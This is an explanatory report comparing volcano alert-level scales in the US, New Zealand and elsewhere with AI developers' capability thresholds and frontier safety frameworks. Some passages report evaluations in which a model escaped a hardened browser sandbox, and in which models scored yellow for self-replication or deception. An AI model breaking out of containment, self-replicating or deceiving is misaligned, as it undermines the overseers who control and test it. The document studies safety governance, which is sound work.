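# Tiered volcano alert levels as a model for AI capability threshold schemes

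## What are volcano alert levels and AI capability thresholds?

A volcano alert level is one step on a ranked scale that an official body uses to state a volcano's condition, its danger or the response it requires. *Volcano alert level systems* (Fearnley and Beaven, 2018) reports that more than 80 volcano observatories operate worldwide. They publish levels so that officials, residents and pilots can follow a volcano's state without interpreting seismic records. An AI capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability, such as skill at helping someone make a biological weapon, at which an AI developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Volcano scales date from the 1980s. AI developers began publishing thresholds in 2023, in policies generally called frontier safety frameworks.

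### The two American scales

The US Geological Survey (USGS), the federal agency responsible for volcano warnings in the United States, runs two four-step scales side by side. Volcano alert levels are for people on the ground. The aviation colour code is for pilots, dispatchers and air-traffic controllers, whose main worry is volcanic ash, because ash can stop a jet engine in flight. USGS, in *U.S. Geological Survey's Alert Notification System for Volcanic Activity* (2006), set out both scales, and the definitions in the Alaska Volcano Observatory's *Volcano alert-levels characterize conditions at U.S. volcanoes* are still the same. In plain words they come to this:

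| Alert level | Meaning on the ground | Aviation colour | Meaning for aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | The volcano is in its typical background state and is not erupting. | Green | The volcano is in its typical background state and is not erupting. |
| Advisory | The volcano shows signs of unrest above its known background level. | Yellow | The volcano shows signs of unrest above its known background level. |
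| Watch | Unrest is high or growing and an eruption has become more likely, at an uncertain time, or an eruption with limited hazards is under way. | Orange | Unrest is high or growing and an eruption has become more likely, at an uncertain time, or an eruption with little or no ash is under way. |
| Warning | A hazardous eruption is imminent, under way or suspected. | Red | An eruption is imminent and likely to put significant ash into the atmosphere, or such an eruption is under way or suspected. |

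USGS took the words Advisory, Watch and Warning from the National Weather Service because emergency managers already knew them from storms. When a volcano is lowered to Advisory from a higher level, its activity has decreased considerably but has not yet returned to background, and scientists keep monitoring it closely in case activity increases again.

The two scales usually move together, with Advisory matching Yellow and Watch matching Orange. They differ when an eruption threatens people on the ground but not aircraft, or the reverse. An eruption that sends lava into a town but produces little ash might warrant Warning on the ground but only Orange for aviation. A huge ash cloud that drifts away from inhabited land might warrant Watch on the ground and Red for aviation.

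USGS does not assign Normal or Green to a volcano without instruments on the ground, because nobody can confirm that it is quiet. The Alaska Volcano Observatory labels such volcanoes Unassigned. If satellites, distant seismometers or eyewitnesses detect activity at one, the observatory assigns it a level. When the activity dies down, the volcano returns to Unassigned rather than Normal.

### Unrest and what observatories measure

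Unrest is activity above a volcano's normal background, and it may or may not lead to an eruption. Observatories look for it mainly in earthquakes, ground deformation (swelling or sinking of the surface) and gas emissions. They also track heat and steam.

Many volcanoes shake and steam for centuries without erupting, so USGS compares each reading with a baseline, which is the range scientists have seen at that volcano since monitoring began, or at similar volcanoes. One measurement outside that range can be enough for an Advisory. The baseline can change, because scientists may at first treat extra steaming or more frequent earthquakes as anomalous and later regard them as normal for that volcano.

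Unrest is also a poor guide to when a volcano will erupt. Some volcanoes erupt within days or weeks of the first signs, and others take a year or more. This is why the definition of Watch leaves the timing open, and why USGS warns that at Advisory an eruption is "by no means certain". USGS also says that a level or colour does not give people enough information to decide what to do. It therefore issues a written notice with each change of level, describing what the volcano is doing, what hazards it poses and what is likely to happen next.

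### Where the scales came from

The modern scales grew out of successful forecasts at Mount St. Helens in Washington State. After the volcano's great eruption in May 1980, a lava dome grew in its crater for six years, with repeated explosions. The pattern was regular enough for the new Cascades Volcano Observatory to learn. Fearnley and Beaven report that the observatory gave accurate warnings of 19 out of 21 explosions, some as much as three weeks ahead, and that this record gave it the confidence to develop an alert scale. The conditions were favourable, though, because this was a single, heavily monitored volcano that behaved in much the same way each time.

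In 1985 the United Nations Disaster Relief Organisation published a handbook on volcanic emergencies that contained one of the earliest volcano alert scales, called "stages of alert". Each stage matched a set of warning signs with an approximate time to the eruption and a recommended response for disaster managers. Later scales also raise the level as the danger appears to rise, but not all of them include a recommended response. The American levels describe only what the volcano is doing, whereas Japan's also specify what people should do.

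The aviation code came from a near-disaster. On 15 December 1989, a Boeing 747 lost power in all four engines during the eruption of Redoubt, a volcano in Alaska. It glided down 4 kilometres before the engines restarted, only 1 kilometre above the nearby peaks. The Alaska Volcano Observatory needed a quick way to tell airlines what Redoubt was doing or might do next, so its scientist in charge and the head of the USGS volcano programme devised a four-colour scheme.

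In a 1990 email that Fearnley and Beaven quote, the scientist in charge recalled first presenting the four-colour scheme to perhaps 30 colleagues, including geologists, seismologists and specialists in ash and mudflows. With so many kinds of expertise in the room, it "almost immediately ballooned to a 6 x 6 matrix". After the meeting, the organisers went back to four colours. A 36-cell grid would have conveyed more of what the scientists knew, but a dispatcher checking dozens of volcanoes along a route needs to read each alert level at a glance.

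The observatory began using the colours in February 1990, while Redoubt was still erupting, and the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body for air travel, adopted the code in 2005. Scales for people on the ground developed more haphazardly, often during a crisis. At Pinatubo in the Philippines, for example, scientists created a five-level scale in 1991. The United States alone had three different systems until USGS replaced them with the present one in 2006. There is still no international standard for ground hazards.

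### The if-then idea in AI

AI developers wrote their threshold scales for dangers that had not yet appeared, whereas the Cascades observatory could check its forecasts against a run of explosions before it settled on a scale. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when language models were little more than chat programs. When it announced version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) described the original problem as how to deal with risks that are absent when the policy is written but could emerge quickly afterwards. Its answer was a conditional commitment to put stricter safeguards in place if a model's abilities passed a certain level.

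To apply a capability threshold, a developer tests a model and adds stronger safeguards if the results show that it has reached the stated capability. These tests, called capability evaluations, range from automated quizzes to laboratory trials with human volunteers. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its tests "early warning evaluations". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes giving the model extra software tools and computing power during these tests, so that the results reflect what a determined user could get out of it.

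Google's staff set a threshold by tracing the main foreseeable ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The threshold is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to do so. The safeguards fall into two broad groups. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering. Deployment measures, such as training a model to refuse certain requests and monitoring how people use it, guard against misuse or harmful behaviour once the model is in use.

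For example, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a threshold called Critical for cyberattack skills. A model meets it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be at that level and immediately tightened its monitoring of the model (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

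OpenAI described further tests in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark for attacking known software flaws, but it might have seen the answers during training. OpenAI's staff therefore built a new set of 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. In the process of working on these, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. By then it had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen the safeguards, and it restricted access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

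The response to Astra began when a threshold crossing was possible but not confirmed, and other companies have also acted at that point. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 after testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In this practice, called precautionary activation, a developer applies the higher level's safeguards without having found that the model crossed the threshold. The nearest volcanic equivalent appears to be raising the alert level on unrest alone.

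### The main schemes and their current names

Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. Most of the commitments in these frameworks are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of them into law.

Anthropic names each threshold after an ability, such as producing novel chemical or biological weapons, and uses the term AI Safety Level (ASL) for numbered sets of safeguards. Until October 2024 it also used ASL for models, which still confuses readers of older writing. ASL-3, the stricter of the two sets it has defined in detail, has applied to relevant models since May 2025. Version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The latest version listed in Anthropic's version history (Anthropic, 2026) is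 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026 and revised the weapons threshold, among other changes.

OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, and applies them separately to biological and chemical abilities, to cybersecurity and to AI self-improvement. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High as abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as abilities that could open new ones. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release. The *Preparedness Framework* also requires safeguards during development for a model at Critical, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework, but two weeks later it was still judging Astra by the 2025 levels.

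Google DeepMind's main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, cover severe harm. In April 2026 it added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels. An update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes this tier as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, counts five critical levels and two tracked ones, and found in late September that the April version of the framework was still the latest. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, assesses that model against both tiers. Google also sets an "alert threshold" just below each critical level, to flag that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. This looks like the closest match in the AI schemes to a volcanologist's Advisory.

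### Uncertain evidence, few steps

After two and a half years, Anthropic admitted that preset capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but these results do not establish that the risk is high. Longer studies would help, but stronger models are available by the time those studies finish. Neither Anthropic nor an observatory with no instruments on a volcano will give an all-clear that its evidence cannot support. In that situation, the Alaska observatory leaves the volcano without a level, while Anthropic applies the stricter safeguards.

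A threshold judgment can rest partly on models that do not exist yet. One of Anthropic's thresholds is met when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November 2026 the company told investors it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because only the earlier one was about a single model, while the later one was about a trend. But a reader told only whether the threshold had been met would struggle to know which kind of judgment was meant, much as a pilot could not tell from an Orange alert alone whether a volcano was restless or already erupting.

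USGS monitors volcanoes it did not create and cannot stop, and it passes its alert levels to other agencies, which decide what to do. An AI developer, by contrast, builds the system it measures, sets the threshold, judges the result and bears much of the burden of acting on it. In both fields, though, people reduce uncertain measurements to a few levels that trigger action. Volcanologists have spent four decades learning how this goes wrong, which raises the question of whether AI schemes have the same faults. No published work appears to compare the two kinds of scheme at length, so any parallels have to be inferred from separate evidence on each.

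## What does each level describe, and can one scale serve every case?

Two observatories could agree on every measurement of a restless volcano and still assign it different levels if their scales describe different things. One scale might rank the volcano's activity, while the other ranks the danger it poses or the action people nearby should take. Potter, Scott and colleagues (2017), in *Challenges and Benefits of Standardising Early Warning Systems*, call the choice of what to describe the foundation of a scale. AI developers face the same choice, since a level can describe a model's abilities, the harm it might cause or the safeguards it needs.

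### Activity, hazard, risk and response

Fearnley and Beaven sort national scales by their focus. New Zealand's levels follow the activity scientists observe. American levels focus on hazards, the dangerous things a volcano may produce. Japanese and Indonesian levels focus on the response and on risk, which also depends on who and what is in the way. Japan's levels specify danger areas and the extent of evacuation, and Indonesia's outline the likely effect on surrounding communities. Montserrat's observatory assigns levels to zones of the island, and a zone's level determines who may enter it.

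These categories overlap. Fearnley and Beaven also write that scientists set both the American and New Zealand levels based on a volcano's current activity, and that neither scale includes instructions on what people should do. But New Zealand reserves levels 3 to 5 for eruptions, while the upper American levels can apply to either unrest or an eruption, depending on the danger. The following comparison applies both sets of definitions to the same five conditions. It is an inference from the wording, not an official conversion.

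| Condition of the volcano | United States, ground level | New Zealand, since 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Minor unrest above background | Advisory | 1 |
| Heightened unrest, eruption more likely, timing uncertain | Watch | 2 |
| Heightened unrest, hazardous eruption judged imminent | Warning | 2 |
| Small eruption with limited hazards | Watch | 3 |
| Major, highly hazardous eruption | Warning | 5 |

The two scales rank the third and fourth conditions in opposite orders. The American scale puts a volcano that is about to produce a hazardous eruption at the top, above one that is already having a small eruption. New Zealand's scale ranks the small eruption higher. The American order is more useful to a resident deciding how worried to be, while New Zealand's makes it clear whether the volcano has erupted.

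A scale based on risk would also account for a volcano's surroundings. Auckland, a city of 1.4 million people, sits on a volcanic field, whereas remote Raoul Island has very few residents. Heightened unrest at either place would be level 2 on New Zealand's current scale, even though an eruption would do far more harm in Auckland.

### New Zealand's redesign

New Zealand has one volcano observatory, at the research institute GNS Science, and an unusually varied set of volcanoes. White Island and Ruapehu erupt often. The calderas, large basins left by past collapses, can produce enormous eruptions but often show unrest without erupting. Scientists there have tried three ways of fitting such different volcanoes onto a scale.

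New Zealand's first scale, from 1994, had five levels, and some levels covered several conditions. Level 3 could mean high and increasing unrest, the start of a minor eruption at a reawakening vent, or more vigorous activity at a volcano that was already active. When Ruapehu became restless late that year, people were unsure which description applied, and the media scrutinised the scale. GNS Science adopted a revised version in September 1995, a week before Ruapehu began a long series of eruptions.

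The 1995 version divided the volcanoes into two groups and gave each its own scale from 0 to 5. For frequently active volcanoes, level 1 meant unrest and levels 2 to 5 meant eruptions of increasing size. Reawakening volcanoes had two levels of unrest and three of eruption. The designers added the second unrest level partly to signal that unrest at a long-quiet volcano may end without an eruption. Many scientists believed that the public, who knew the country's cone-shaped volcanoes better than its other types, expected unrest to lead to an eruption.

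This separated unrest from eruption, but a level no longer meant the same thing across the country. Level 2 meant an eruption at Ruapehu but heightened unrest at a caldera. The same unrest would have been level 1 at Ruapehu.

The two-scale system lasted until a review between 2010 and 2014, in which Potter and colleagues interviewed scientists and users, observed them at work and analysed documents. Many participants disliked having two scales. Nobody had defined whether a volcano's group depended on the time since its last eruption or on how often it erupted, and a volcano could change groups, as an eruption at Raoul Island in 2006 had shown. The reviewers considered regrouping the volcanoes by type, likely eruption size, tectonic setting, risk or region. A separate scale for each volcano would have suited local conditions best, but it would have produced at least 15 scales, most of them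 for the same small group of scientists and officials, and the reviewers settled on one scale for all the volcanoes.

They then had to choose its foundation. Participants considered five:

- observed activity, as in the 1995 scales;
- hazard, based on a volcano's eruptive history and how far its effects could reach;
- the process underground, from no magma to a large outpouring of it;
- risk, which adds the exposure and vulnerability of people;
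- a mixture, such as activity during unrest and the reach of the hazards during an eruption.

Scientists preferred levels that describe volcanic activity because they felt most competent to judge it and expected that ranking it would involve less uncertainty and allow faster warnings. Users were more evenly divided, with a slight preference for a mixture. One emergency manager wanted a description of the activity to understand events and a statement of the hazard to know how to respond, because "people get twitchy about instructions given without context and justification".

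The final scale ranks activity and has a separate column listing the hazards to expect at each level. This gives users the information they asked for, but the ranking is still the one the scientists preferred.

The reviewers left out nearly all forecasting language. Volcanologists can forecast some of New Zealand's volcanoes better than others, and a forecast built into a level would limit when they could use that level. Potter and colleagues give the example of a level 2 definition that included the words "eruption expected within the next two weeks". Scientists who saw heightened unrest but did not expect an eruption that soon could not raise the level to report the unrest. Forecasts therefore go into the bulletins that accompany the levels, where scientists can tailor them to each volcano. The American definition of Watch does include a loose forecast.

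The scale's wording also had to fit every volcano. The designers wrote "vent" instead of "crater" because some of the country's craters are very large and eruptions can occur on a volcano's flank. They described hazards as reaching "near" or "beyond" the volcano instead of giving distances. GNS Science drafted a guide with examples of typical activity at different volcanoes so that "minor", "moderate" and "major" would be applied to eruptions consistently.

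The new scale took effect on 1 July 2014. Potter and colleagues report that it worked satisfactorily over the next few years, including during small eruptions at White Island. But several of them work for GNS Science, and their examples are mostly minor episodes, so their report is weak evidence of how the scale would perform in a major crisis.

### How widely one scale can apply

USGS managers imposed the 2006 national alert scale on all five of the agency's observatories. Fearnley, McGuire and colleagues studied the change at each observatory in *Standardisation of the USGS Volcano Alert Level System (VALS)* (2012) and concluded that social, political and economic pressures had driven the change more than each region's scientific needs had. Fearnley and Beaven mention pressures such as emergency policy after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and demand from the states for consistent terms.

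With a common scale, emergency staff have only one set of terms to learn, and people who recognise and trust a warning spend less time looking for confirmation before they act. But according to Potter and colleagues, a heavily standardised warning can lose its local meaning and be of little help in an unusual situation. Several American observatories run separate scales for hazards that the national levels don't cover well, such as volcanic gas in Hawaii and mudflows in the Cascades. Fearnley, McGuire and colleagues recommended a less prescriptive national scale that observatories could adapt to local needs, rather than further uniformity.

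The aviation colour code is the only volcano scale in use worldwide, and even it has caused problems for low-level domestic and private flights.

The World Organization of Volcano Observatories (WOVO) does not endorse a common alert scale for hazards on the ground. Its *Volcanic Alert Levels vary across the world* explains that volcanoes behave differently, some are much better monitored than others, and populations have different needs. Colours and numbers also carry different meanings in different cultures. Fearnley and Beaven cite an earlier review by Scott, who discussed a common scale at volcano conferences in the late 1990s and early 2000s and concluded that international uniformity was impossible. Potter and colleagues recommend a single scale for New Zealand but call a worldwide one inadvisable and unfeasible.

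These positions are consistent if how widely a scale should apply depends on who uses it. An airline dispatcher deals with one hazard from many volcanoes, and a colour that changed meaning at each border would be dangerous. A town beside a volcano has to deal with many hazards from that volcano, so it gains little from a worldwide definition. Emergency officials in New Zealand are in between, since the same people may have to respond to any volcano in the country.

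People who use alerts for the same volcano may also need different amounts of detail. At Popocatépetl in Mexico, emergency authorities use seven levels, while the public sees only three colours (green, yellow and red). Officials can therefore sometimes step up their preparations without changing the public alert. Fearnley and Beaven describe an online survey from 2012 to 2014 in which people perceived more risk when the alert was higher. This suggests that the colours mean something to the public, although an online sample may not represent the people living closest to the volcano.

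### Anthropic's numbered levels

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) described its AI Safety Levels as "modeled loosely" on the US government's biosafety levels, which are standards for handling dangerous biological materials. A biosafety level specifies how to contain a material and does not rise when an accident becomes more likely, whereas a volcano alert level is useful because it changes with the danger. In Anthropic's scheme, tests during training were supposed to provide the warning by detecting signs that a model was approaching the next level.

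Anthropic pointed out that the analogy was imperfect because even the highest biosafety levels cover germs that already exist, while the higher ASLs would have to cover AI systems that nobody had yet built. It therefore defined only the first three levels. ASL-1 was for systems that obviously posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program, ASL-2 for the models of the day, and ASL-3 for the next level of risk. Anthropic promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before training its first ASL-3 model.

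According to a footnote in the scheme, an ASL was primarily a set of safety measures, but it was convenient to call a model "ASL-3" if its abilities merited those measures. From the start, the label could describe either a model's abilities or the required response.

ASL-3 also covered two different conditions. A model qualified if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Anthropic defined those early signs as a 50% success rate on a set of tasks. As with New Zealand's 1994 table, someone who knew only that a model was ASL-3 could not tell which danger it posed.

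In October 2024, Anthropic separated the two meanings by reserving the term ASL for safeguards in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which let it match safeguards to particular dangers. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from May of that year, if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use biological or other mass-casualty weapons, it needed the ASL-3 protections against both misuse and theft. If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, it needed the ASL-3 protection against theft and a written case that risks from the model pursuing harmful goals of its own were acceptably low, but it did not automatically need the ASL-3 protections against misuse. Anthropic also stopped treating early signs of self-replication as a trigger for ASL-3, because it decided that abilities at that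 level did not require such strong safeguards.

In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each new level by the time it had developed models at the level below, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It would instead reconsider the whole list of thresholds each time it moved to a stronger set of safeguards. The numbers for thresholds and safeguards already didn't always match. The threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work was called AI R&D-4, but it required the ASL-3 security standard.

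Unrest and eruption at one volcano can be put in a rough order, even if countries disagree about some of the steps. A single scale fits AI models poorly because skill in biology and skill in AI research are separate abilities, and a model may be far ahead in one of them. OpenAI avoids this problem by rating each area of danger separately, much as American observatories have separate scales for gas and mudflows.

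Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives its thresholds names instead of numbers. Version 3.4, which replaced version 3.3 on 8 July 2026, lists four thresholds. Anthropic still uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs) for the protections on its existing models, but for future models it now prefers to ask for a strong argument that the risk is low.

The four thresholds are also based on different things. Two concern a model's ability to help produce chemical or biological weapons. A third, for misaligned AI systems, depends partly on how heavily people rely on a system and how much access it has to sensitive assets. This makes it closer to a volcano scale based on risk, because the same model could be above or below the threshold depending on where people use it. The fourth, for automated research, may describe a trend in AI progress rather than a particular model. These differences are easier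 to see now that the thresholds have separate names instead of a shared number.

### Twelve companies, twelve frameworks

Other developers have written their own schemes, with their own terms. In an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found that the number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025. METR, a non-profit that works on AI safety, lists 12 such companies in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Naver, G42 and Nvidia. It counts capability thresholds among the elements their policies have in common. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act classifies applications of AI by their risk (*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, 2026).

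The resemblance is weaker in the details. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54%. Much of the variation therefore came from commitments that one company had made and others had not.

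These scores measure written commitments against a demanding standard that some of the same researchers helped develop. They don't measure how safely a company behaves. Anthropic and Google have both revised their policies since. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, which for Stelling and colleagues means stating a maximum probability and severity of harm. Thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without conditions that anyone could check. Several companies also judged risk relative to their competitors, so their standards could fall together.

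New Zealand's volcanologists also use vague words, but GNS Science drafted a guide to what "minor" and "major" look like at different volcanoes. AI developers have a harder task because they cannot draw examples from past AI catastrophes. They could still publish worked examples of test results on either side of a threshold, which would make it easier to compare one company's "severe" with another's.

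For now, the law mostly works with each company's own scale. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must set clear and measurable risk thresholds, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), but they set the thresholds themselves.

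The case against a common scale for volcanoes applies only partly to AI. Like a dispatcher looking at a dozen volcanoes, a regulator comparing models from a dozen developers would benefit from terms that always mean the same thing. But a model's danger also depends on who can use it and under what restrictions, and those conditions vary as much as volcanoes do.

### Green, yellow and red zones

A framework from China takes those conditions into account. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published it in July 2025. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), they meant it as an example for other developers to adopt. Its red line marks an unacceptable outcome, such as making harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread, and its yellow line gives early warning that a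 model is getting close. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) had earlier proposed yellow lines as a complement to policies like Anthropic's, with only basic testing for models below the line and more rigorous checks for those above it.

The two lines create three zones, which Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines by what a developer should do. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine deployment with continuous monitoring. One in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and one in the red zone requires a halt to development, deployment or both. Each colour combines a judgment of risk with a response, so the scheme is closer to the Japanese and Indonesian volcano scales than to the American ones.

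The familiar colours can mislead because they mean different things in different schemes. Yellow in the aviation code only describes the volcano, and airlines decide for themselves what to do, whereas yellow in the Shanghai framework calls for limits on how a developer deploys a model.

The laboratory tested the scheme on 18 models, all now long superseded, and gave separate results for each area of danger. A single colour for each model would have hidden nearly all the differences between these areas. No model crossed a red line. All were green for cyberattacks and for uncontrolled AI research, but most were yellow for persuasion and manipulation. Several reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, were yellow for self-replication or deception. For biological and chemical dangers, the researchers could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the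 yellow zone.

The framework's designers place the lines by considering where people will use a model, who or what might cause harm with it, and which abilities would make that harm possible. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the first two can matter. This companion framework, written for Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can check who its users are, filter their requests and cut off those who misuse it. It loses all these controls once it publishes the weights, and others can remove the model's safety training with a little further training.

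Tse and colleagues therefore conclude that an open-weight model should cross the same threshold at a lower level of ability. They also recommend testing it after trying to remove its safeguards, because a more dangerous version than the one the developer released may end up in circulation. Their thresholds also depend on society's defences, such as cybersecurity and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, so the same model could be above the threshold in one society and below it in another.

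Under New Zealand's 1995 scales, too, the same unrest could have a different number depending on the volcano's group. This was confusing because the levels were supposed to rank activity. It is more defensible in a scheme based on risk, but people cannot tell from the colour alone how capable a model is. Someone comparing two yellow models would need to know how each developer had released its model and what protections were in place.

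The response has to differ too, because the usual yellow-zone measures depend on the developer controlling access. Tse and colleagues therefore replace full release with options such as staged release or access for approved researchers. They cite Z.AI's own GLM-5.3, which vetted security partners tested first. Z.AI then widened access and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A developer that discovers after publication that a model belongs in the red zone cannot withdraw the weights, so any remaining protection has to come from the people and companies that host, use or defend against the model.

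## How do volcano observatories decide which level applies?

At each of the five USGS volcano observatories, the scientist in charge decides which alert level applies to a volcano. This is a senior volcanologist who holds the post for three to five years and usually follows the consensus of the staff. *Standardising the USGS volcano alert level system* (Fearnley, 2011) describes how the observatories make these decisions. Fearnley spent 18 weeks with USGS in 2007 and 2008, sat in on staff meetings and read internal documents about the scale's design. According to Fearnley and Beaven, the research included 93 interviews between 2007 and 2009 with scientists and with people who use their alerts, such as emergency managers, weather forecasters, park staff and journalists. Some of the routines may have changed since then.

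### From the first alarm to the notice

The process usually starts with readings from seismometers, GPS stations, gas sensors, webcams and satellites. These instruments produce more data than anyone can watch, so computers raise an alarm when a reading passes a preset limit, such as an earthquake of magnitude 3. The scientist on duty, who carries a pager, then checks whether the signal is real, because storms, helicopters and explosions can disturb the instruments and the equipment that relays the data can fail. Scientists set the alarm limits separately for each volcano, so the automatic step also depends on human judgment.

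The staff then compare the reading with the volcano's background activity. A scientist at the Cascades observatory compared the difficulty to medicine, telling Fearnley that doctors may know what share of people have a heart attack by the age of 63 but can't say whether a particular patient will. A long record of the volcano helps, but few volcanoes have one. Diana Roman, a volcanologist interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *Will We Ever Be Able To Forecast Volcanic Eruptions Like Weather?* (2026), said that only "a handful of Cadillac volcanoes" have permanent monitoring networks. Even some of the most dangerous volcanoes in the Cascades have only a limited number of sensors.

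If the monitoring readings look abnormal, the scientist in charge meets a committee to work out what they mean. The committee typically includes a deputy and specialists in earthquakes, ground deformation, gas and satellite images. The group compares the different kinds of data with one another, with the volcano's history and with similar volcanoes, then sketches a best case, a worst case and a most likely case.

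Observatories need several kinds of data because any one of them can mislead. *Volcano observatory best practices (VOBP) workshops* (Pallister, Papale and colleagues, 2019), a summary of three meetings that brought together most of the world's observatories, notes that a large increase in sulphur dioxide does not always accompany a strong eruption, and that volcanologists have no commonly accepted way to infer the size of a coming eruption from the unrest before it. Jessica Johnson, a geophysicist, told Quanta Magazine that only half of the unrest that looks likely to end in an eruption does so.

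The wider staff then discuss the level. In 2008 Fearnley attended a meeting at the Cascades Volcano Observatory about whether to lower Mount St. Helens from Advisory to Normal. Nearly all the staff came, and the University of Washington and other agencies joined by telephone. Each group of specialists presented its data, the possible interpretations and its consensus, and the other groups asked questions. Many scientists thought the volcano was no longer active, but some data suggested otherwise. The scientist in charge kept the level at Advisory and planned to review the data a month later.

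At GNS Science in New Zealand, the monitoring team votes on the alert level. Staff regard this process as democratic, but the consensus does not bind the scientist in charge, who may know of social or institutional factors that the others don't.

Alaskan volcanoes can erupt too suddenly for a meeting, so the scientist in charge there may change the level after consulting only the people who saw the monitoring data. One Alaskan scientist told Fearnley that early decisions are strategic and involve a large group, while decisions close to an eruption are tactical and are made by a few people who have to act very quickly. Observatories could not always set the level themselves. In the early years of the Long Valley observatory in California, the protocol left the decision to the director of USGS, who might never have worked at a volcano observatory.

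After the decision, staff telephone the key agencies in a set order that reflects local factors such as who owns the land. Officials can use these calls to ask why the level has changed. Staff then email a written notice to everyone on the observatory's mailing lists, with separate versions for aviation and for people on the ground.

Other countries divide the work differently. Papale, in *Rational volcanic hazard forecasts and the use of volcanic alert levels*, explains that in Italy the national Department of Civil Protection formally sets the level, usually on the advice of a commission of scientists. The observatories supply data and expert evaluations but take no part in the decision. Japan's levels include what people should do, so staff at the Japan Meteorological Agency decide on that response at the same time as they assess the volcano.

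### Mauna Loa, 2015 to 2022

Most decisions are slower than the ones in Alaska. In September 2015 the Hawaiian Volcano Observatory raised Mauna Loa from Normal to Advisory after earthquakes and ground deformation had exceeded their usual rates for many months. Magma was collecting in shallow reservoirs and putting pressure on the summit.

In a Hawaii Tribune-Herald column, *The art (and science) of assigning volcano alerts levels*, the observatory's scientists wrote that it is difficult to set specific thresholds for changing a level. They look at all the monitoring data, earlier patterns of unrest and eruption, and what they know about the processes inside each volcano, and they typically discuss a change at length before making it.

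Mauna Loa did not erupt for another seven years. The unrest died down, and the observatory returned the volcano to Normal in 2018. It raised the level to Advisory again in July 2019, after several more months of earthquakes and deformation above background. In the autumn of 2022, earthquakes beneath the summit became much more frequent. The observatory began issuing daily updates, in which it described the volcano as in heightened unrest, but kept the level at Advisory. Mauna Loa erupted late on 27 November, and the observatory went straight from Advisory to Warning.

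The observatory never used Watch before the eruption, even though the definition of Watch uses the word "heightened". The definition also requires an increased potential for eruption, and the staff could reasonably have doubted that this condition was met. With hindsight, though, Watch would have fitted those last weeks at least as well as Advisory did.

### What the definitions leave open

The American definitions use "elevated" for unrest at Advisory, "heightened or escalating" for unrest at Watch, and "imminent" for a hazardous eruption at Warning. None of these terms has a numerical threshold. Whether unrest is "elevated" depends on the background level, which scientists may revise. The definitions don't specify when elevated unrest becomes heightened, and "imminent" could mean an hour or several days.

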